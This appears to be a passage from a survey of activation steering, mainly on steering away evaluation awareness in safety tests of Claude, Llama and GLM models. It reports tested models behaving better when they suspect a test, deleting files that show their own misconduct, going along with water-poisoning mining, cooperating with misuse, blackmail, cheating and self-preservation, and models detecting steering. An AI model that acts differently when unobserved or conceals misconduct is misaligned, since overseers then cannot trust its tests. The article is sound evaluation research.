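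Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways its developers did not want, and steering during training can limit this. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on data that openly showed one of three traits (evil, sycophancy or hallucination). They also fine-tuned the models on data that only contained mistakes, such as wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Some of this data also made the models more evil or sycophantic on questions unrelated to mathematics.

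A language model wrote opposing system prompts for each trait, one asking for the trait and one against it. The trait's vector was the difference in average activations between the two sets of replies. The distance that fine-tuning moved a model along this vector correlated with how much of the trait it showed afterwards, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. The vectors could also be used before training to identify data likely to cause such a shift.

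One of Chen and colleagues' remedies is to subtract the vector from the fine-tuned model's activations. This reduced the traits, but strong steering also lowered accuracy on MMLU. Their other remedy, preventative steering, adds the vector for the bad trait during training and removes it when training ends.

This sounds like the wrong way round, but a simple model shows why it can work. Suppose the training data calls for a push of size $t$ along the trait's direction. The steering supplies $\alpha$, and the weights learn to supply $w$. Training then minimises

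$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w + \alpha - t)^2$$

and the minimum is at $w = t - \alpha$. If $t$ is 5 and $\alpha$ is 4, the weights learn a push of only 1, and that is all that remains once the vector is gone. Without steering they would have learned the full 5. Real training involves many directions and layers, so the cancellation won't be this clean.

In the experiments, preventative steering limited all three traits and preserved MMLU accuracy better than subtracting the vector after training. When the training data was designed to teach a trait, steering a single layer did not always stop it, and steering several layers worked better. The finished model needs no intervention when it runs, so preventative steering avoids disturbing every token of every reply. But the developer has to know in advance which trait to guard against, and in the simple model, an $\alpha$ that is too large would train the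 weights to push in the opposite direction.

### Should steering count as adaptation?

Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering, like prompting and fine-tuning, is a form of model adaptation, which means fitting a finished model to a new purpose. Steering has precedents in language models older than the transformers discussed here. In 2017, researchers found a single unit in a text-generating network that tracked sentiment, and they could make the network's output positive or negative by fixing that unit's value.

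They propose eight criteria for comparing methods and rate each method from the existing literature. In this table, "good" means that studies commonly demonstrate the quality, "poor" that they report it as a limitation, and "mixed" that the evidence is divided or thin:

| Criterion | Prompting | Difference in means | Trained vectors | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability on similar inputs | mixed | good | good | mixed |
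| Generalisation to new settings | mixed | mixed | good | good |
| Few side effects | mixed | good | good | good |
| Computing cost | good | good | mixed | poor |
| Amount of data needed | good | good | mixed | poor |
| Combining several adaptations | good | mixed | mixed | mixed |
| Ease of use | good | mixed | mixed | mixed |
| Reversibility | good | good | good | good |

Ostermann and colleagues rate full fine-tuning as reliable but costly and hard to reverse, and they see steering as a local, reversible alternative.

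Some of these ratings are hard to accept. All three kinds of steering are rated better than prompting for side effects, which conflicts with the damage that Yang and colleagues measured. Difference-in-means vectors are rated good for reliability, which fits poorly with the finding that they can push many individual inputs the wrong way. Ostermann and colleagues note that the ratings leave out differences in performance. Two methods can therefore get the same ratings even when one works far better, as prompting did compared with difference in means on AxBench.

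The argument also relies on steering having predictable effects, at least at some points in the model. Hewitt's four-task vector makes that harder to assume without testing each vector at the strength in use. But fine-tuning also has unpredictable effects, as when models became evil after training on bad mathematics, and it is still considered adaptation. Unpredictability therefore doesn't weaken the argument much.

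Astra's edit is more of a problem for Ostermann and colleagues' definition of steering as a change made without updating parameters. Under that definition, the same push along $u$ counts as steering if a program adds it during generation and as a weight update if the program stores it in $W$. The stored version is no harder to reverse, because a developer who has kept $u$ and $v$ can subtract $uv^{\top}$ from $W$. For a comparison, the more important differences are how many directions a method can change, what information sets their strength, and whether anyone trained the directions on the task.

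## Steering in safety tests of Claude models

Most of the experiments so far compared steering with a prompt that asks for the same behaviour. Prompting is less suited to safety testing, because testers want to know how a model behaves when it does not treat the situation as a test, which is hard to ask for in a prompt. Anthropic has used activation steering for this purpose on several Claude models, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

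### Why "this is real" may not work

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The model may mention the test in its reasoning or reply, or the recognition may appear only in its activations. If a model behaves better in tests than elsewhere, the tests make it look safer than it is.

A line in the prompt saying that the situation is real can itself be evidence of a test, because testers have more reason to write such a line than ordinary users do. If it appeared in 2% of tests and 0.1% of real conversations, it would multiply the odds of a test by 20. The rest of the prompt can also reveal that it is a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activations could separate test prompts from deployment prompts, and that the probes classified current safety tests as tests. In Bigelow and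 colleagues' terms, a prompt adds evidence, which the model can discount, while a steering vector shifts the prior.

Prompting sometimes works better than steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model that writes a certain marker more often when its prompt mentions an evaluation. Telling the model in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's rate close to zero on every dataset. Steering vectors were less effective. Telling the model that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, possibly because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. The wording matters a lot, and with an ordinary model, testers have no marker for checking which wording worked.

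Testers can also change the test to reduce evaluation awareness. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that this awareness in open models depended on how plausible the task was. Removing instructions for the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated the awareness even in capable models.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report released with Sonnet 4.5, describes 100 invented scenarios in which the model could misbehave and apparently get away with it. Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, but in over 80% of its replies it mentioned that it might be in a test. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model's good behaviour depended on recognising this possibility.

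The researchers collected 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features. Four of these had become more active on misalignment tests during training, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content". The researchers found the other six less systematically, for example by checking which features were active when the model mentioned a test. Each of the remaining four directions was the difference between the model's activations on two short prompts. In one pair, the first prompt describes an AI being tested in a simulated conversation, and the second describes an AI talking with a user.

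They then subtracted each direction from the activations at every token. They set the strengths by hand, looking for the largest visible effect that did not badly degrade the text, and excluded replies that a classifier marked as garbled. These are the results on three tests:

| Test | Replies mentioning a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, most effective direction | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
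|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the invented scenarios, every direction made the model mention tests less often. Most directions produced misaligned actions in either none or 1% to 5% of cases. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE features of the same length as the chosen ones. These reduced mentions of tests less than the chosen features did and produced no misaligned actions, which is evidence that the effect depended on the choice of features and not just on the strength of the steering.

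However, the control matched only the SAE features in length and kind, not the four vectors of varying length made from pairs of prompts. Each of those vectors also came from a single pair, so it may include unintended differences between the two prompts, as in Activation Addition.

In one scenario, the model could delete files that showed its own misconduct. Without steering, it refused and did not mention being tested. With the testing-versus-conversation vector subtracted, it deleted the files. Anthropic takes this as a sign that unspoken awareness of being tested may have contributed to the refusal. But the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about whether to do so, which is unusual for its misaligned replies. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may instead have impaired its reasoning.

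Anthropic also steered Sonnet 4.5 in longer audits, in which another model sets up a situation and tries to draw out bad behaviour. In one, Sonnet 4.5 ran mining operations that were poisoning downstream villages' water. Without steering, it called the situation a test and declined to take part. When Anthropic subtracted the "fake or suspicious content" feature, the model kept maximising production and described the harm to health as a manageable trade-off. Most of the increase in bad behaviour came from the model going along with a harmful situation instead of pursuing a harmful goal of its own.

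A version of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training misbehaved more than the final version under the same steering, so training had improved the model's behaviour in some way that did not depend on recognising tests. Anthropic also examined 1,000 unsteered replies from the earlier version. Among those that did not mention a test, the activity of the four features that had grown in training weakly predicted which replies were misaligned. This suggests that the features play a small part in the model's behaviour even when no one steers them.

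Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness. Recognising a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles, so this dependence need not involve deliberate deception.

### A model whose deployment behaviour is known

Nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 would act in these scenarios if it took them to be real, so Anthropic could not check whether steering produced that behaviour. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training a model to behave differently in evaluation and deployment in a way they already knew. They trained Llama Nemotron 49B to use type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during evaluation but not in deployment.

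The researchers first trained the model on documents that described it as having this habit and as treating a particular cue in the prompt as a sure sign of a test. They then trained it to write type hints in evaluation settings. They intended this to resemble how evaluation awareness might arise naturally, where a model learns facts about tests from text and training then rewards acting on them.

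They took the steering vector from the original model, before either step. That model had not learned the habit, so the vector had to work through a general representation of being in a test or in deployment, rather than just a direction for "type hints in tests". Testers of a real model are in a similar position, because they do not know in advance what the model does differently when unobserved.

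Steering suppressed the trained model's evaluation awareness and made it write code as it would in deployment, even when the cue was present. In a later rerun, the model had to begin its reply with Python code, so it could not discuss tests first, and steering still had an effect.

This is good evidence that the method can work, but the trained habit was simple and harmless. A model's refusal to blackmail someone probably depends more on how it represents the situation than its use of type hints does, so steering away from "test" could also disturb its ethical judgement.

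### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic repeated the experiments on Claude Opus 4.5 and then on Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 *System Card* (2026) covers four vectors. Two came from Hua and colleagues' contrasting system prompts, one was the testing-versus-conversation vector, and one contrasted a fictional scenario with a real one. The controls were now pairs of sentences too, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving.

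The program subtracted a vector at every layer:

$$x^{l} \;\rightarrow\; x^{l} - 0.1\,c\,v^{l}$$

The number $c$ is the same for all layers. Anthropic chose it so that a strength of 1 corresponds to the average length of an activation in the middle layer. Above a strength of roughly 0.1, the model began to produce strange output. The pushes add up from layer to layer, so ten pushes of strength 0.1 in the same direction could together be as long as a typical activation, unless the layers in between counteract them.

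In the audits, the testing-versus-conversation vector had a much larger effect than the other three vectors and the controls. Subtracting it made Opus 4.6 mention tests less and misbehave moderately more. Most of the added misbehavior was cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. The steered model scored worse than unsteered Opus 4.5 but still better than unsteered Sonnet 4.5.

Steering hardly changed the results of other tests. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime stayed near zero with every vector, even where the models talked about tests substantially less. So did sycophancy and willingness to deceive users. Anthropic also looked for sandbagging on two sets of biology questions and found that steering had no significant effect on accuracy.

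Anthropic gives two possible explanations for the increase in misuse. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than the tests suggest. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises suspicious requests, including those from real users. In that case, steering would have removed a safeguard that works in deployment. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because steering would increase misuse in the tests either way.

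### Mythos, Fable and the cards since

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview again has a section on inhibiting evaluation awareness, alongside measurements of awareness that the model does not put into words. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models, but with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

By the time of Mythos 5.2, in November 2026, the published figures mostly measured how common awareness of being tested was. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audits reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects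 that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The earlier steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were designed to measure this effect, which matters more now that 43% of audits are affected.

A prompt can provide part of the answer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a programming task that invites cheating and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick test on a single environment, but it shows that prompting can work well for telling a model that it is in a test, since the model has little reason to doubt it. Testers need steering mainly when they want a model to believe that it is not in a test.

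### Control vectors that are not neutral

The most serious objection to Anthropic's method comes from a team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The team repeated the Opus 4.6 approach on GLM-5, an open model, in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, describes the results.

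One control vector, made from two sentences about placing a book on the bottom or the top shelf, changed the blackmail rate about as much as the vector from Hua and colleagues' prompts. The model usually resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, but when steered towards the top shelf it said that it was in an evaluation and did not blackmail anyone. Effects did not always grow steadily with steering strength.

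The two directions of the shelf vector had opposite effects, so general damage to the model doesn't fully explain them. The vector may happen to contain a component related to evaluation or to blackmail. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to any given direction (in 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine is about 0.016), but differences between real sentences may be more alike. Raj's results fit this idea, since vectors made from real answers with shuffled labels were harder for CAA to beat than random vectors.

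That would also explain why the controls in different studies disagree:

| Model | Control | Effect of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Random SAE features | No misaligned actions on the invented scenarios |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Unrelated sentence pairs | Much smaller than that of the strongest vector |
| GLM-5 | Unrelated sentence pairs | As large as that of an evaluation vector |
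| Llama 3.1 8B | Matched random vectors | None of the effects of the learned direction |

The last row comes from *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which steered Llama 3.1 8B at three layers and measured the effect on three tasks. This result only partly answers the objection, because random vectors are the easier kind of control to beat. The Opus 4.6 result is a better answer, because its controls were sentence pairs and the testing-versus-conversation vector still stood out in the audits, though the other three evaluation vectors did not.

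Control vectors are still useful after the AISI result, but a few of them are not enough. If an evaluation vector were no different from 19 controls, it would still have the largest effect one time in 20, so a researcher needs at least that many controls before having the largest effect is good evidence. A researcher who tests several evaluation vectors and reports the best one needs even more. According to Smith, the AISI team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real differences between behaviour in tests and elsewhere, but wants more work before anyone relies on them.

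Results on other models are also mixed. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used Hua and colleagues' approach to check whether evaluation awareness was hiding a tendency towards self-preservation. In Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, suppressing awareness changed almost nothing, while steering towards it lowered the self-preservation rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. In Qwen3-30B-Thinking, steering in either direction lowered the rate, from 33.2% to 22.4% in one direction and 27.0% in the other. A vector that acted only on evaluation awareness should not have the same effect in both directions, although that model's results vary a lot between runs. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that the effect of test awareness on safety differs between models.

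Part of the problem may be that "test" covers several ideas. In follow-up experiments to *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, the vectors for a human grader and an automated grader were very similar, perhaps because both mostly represent the presence of a grader. Steering towards a human grader reduced misaligned behaviour. The AISI team tried vectors that change the model's representation of the test's purpose, such as measuring safety or capability, instead of that of whether there is a test. Early results suggested that these vectors were at least as effective.

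Editing individual neurons may be more precise than using a steering vector. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) compared the two methods in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. At similar refusal rates, the neuron edits reduced the model's talk of being tested far more than the vector did. A vector may also weaken refusals directly, so neuron edits could let testers reduce this talk with less of that risk.

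### Less talk of tests, or less awareness

A vector may stop a model from mentioning a test without changing whether it recognises one. Anthropic checked this on Opus 4.6 in the blackmail scenario. The researchers applied an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words, to 50 randomly chosen tokens from each reply. If any description suggested awareness of an evaluation, they counted the reply as showing awareness. Steering nearly eliminated spoken awareness. It also substantially reduced unspoken awareness, but the rate remained fairly high.

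That rate may be too high, because one positive result out of 50 is enough to label a reply as aware. If the oracle wrongly reported awareness for 2% of tokens, and the errors were independent, it would mislabel 64% of completely unaware replies ($1 - 0.98^{50}$). But other evidence also points to unspoken awareness in this model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so.

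If some awareness survives steering, the near-zero blackmail rates are less reassuring. Opus 4.6 may have behaved well because it would never blackmail anyone, or because the vector left it with enough awareness to affect its behaviour. The measured increase in misbehaviour is a minimum estimate of the effect of removing all awareness only if misbehaviour rises steadily as awareness falls, and the AISI results on GLM-5 make that doubtful.

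The objection applies less to some results. Steering changed Sonnet 4.5's decision about the incriminating files even though the unsteered reply had not mentioned a test, and it changed the code of Hua and colleagues' model when that model had no chance to discuss tests. In those cases, the vector must have affected more than what the model said about tests, but it is harder to say whether it affected awareness or something else. *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts fairly well but did not identify sabotage.

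### Models that detect steering

Steering could also defeat its own purpose if a model notices it. Steering is rare outside research, so a model that detects a steering vector has strong evidence that it is in an experiment.

In late 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can notice steering by adding a vector for a concept and asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, ran similar experiments on a wide range of models and calls the results "fairly messy". Other factors can explain much of the apparent detection in open models, though Shiller could not test the most capable closed models this way.

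Training makes detection much more reliable. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open models to report whether someone had added a vector and which concept it represented. The best model detected about 95% of vectors for concepts absent from its training and named about 71% of them, with no false alarms on the unsteered controls. This ability extended to vectors made by other methods only if they pointed in directions similar to those of the training vectors.

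A model that detects a steering vector might also resist it. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* compares steering to a drug that a person can recognise and try to counteract while still feeling its effects, and suggests that methods that produce more realistic activations may keep working longer. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's experiments, however, the models trained to detect steering were more susceptible to it than the originals. Their ability to detect steering also came from training for that purpose, which a developer has no reason to give a model it plans to test by steering. If a model has not had this training, testers can at least search its reasoning under steering for remarks about tampering, though they would miss any detection that does not appear there.
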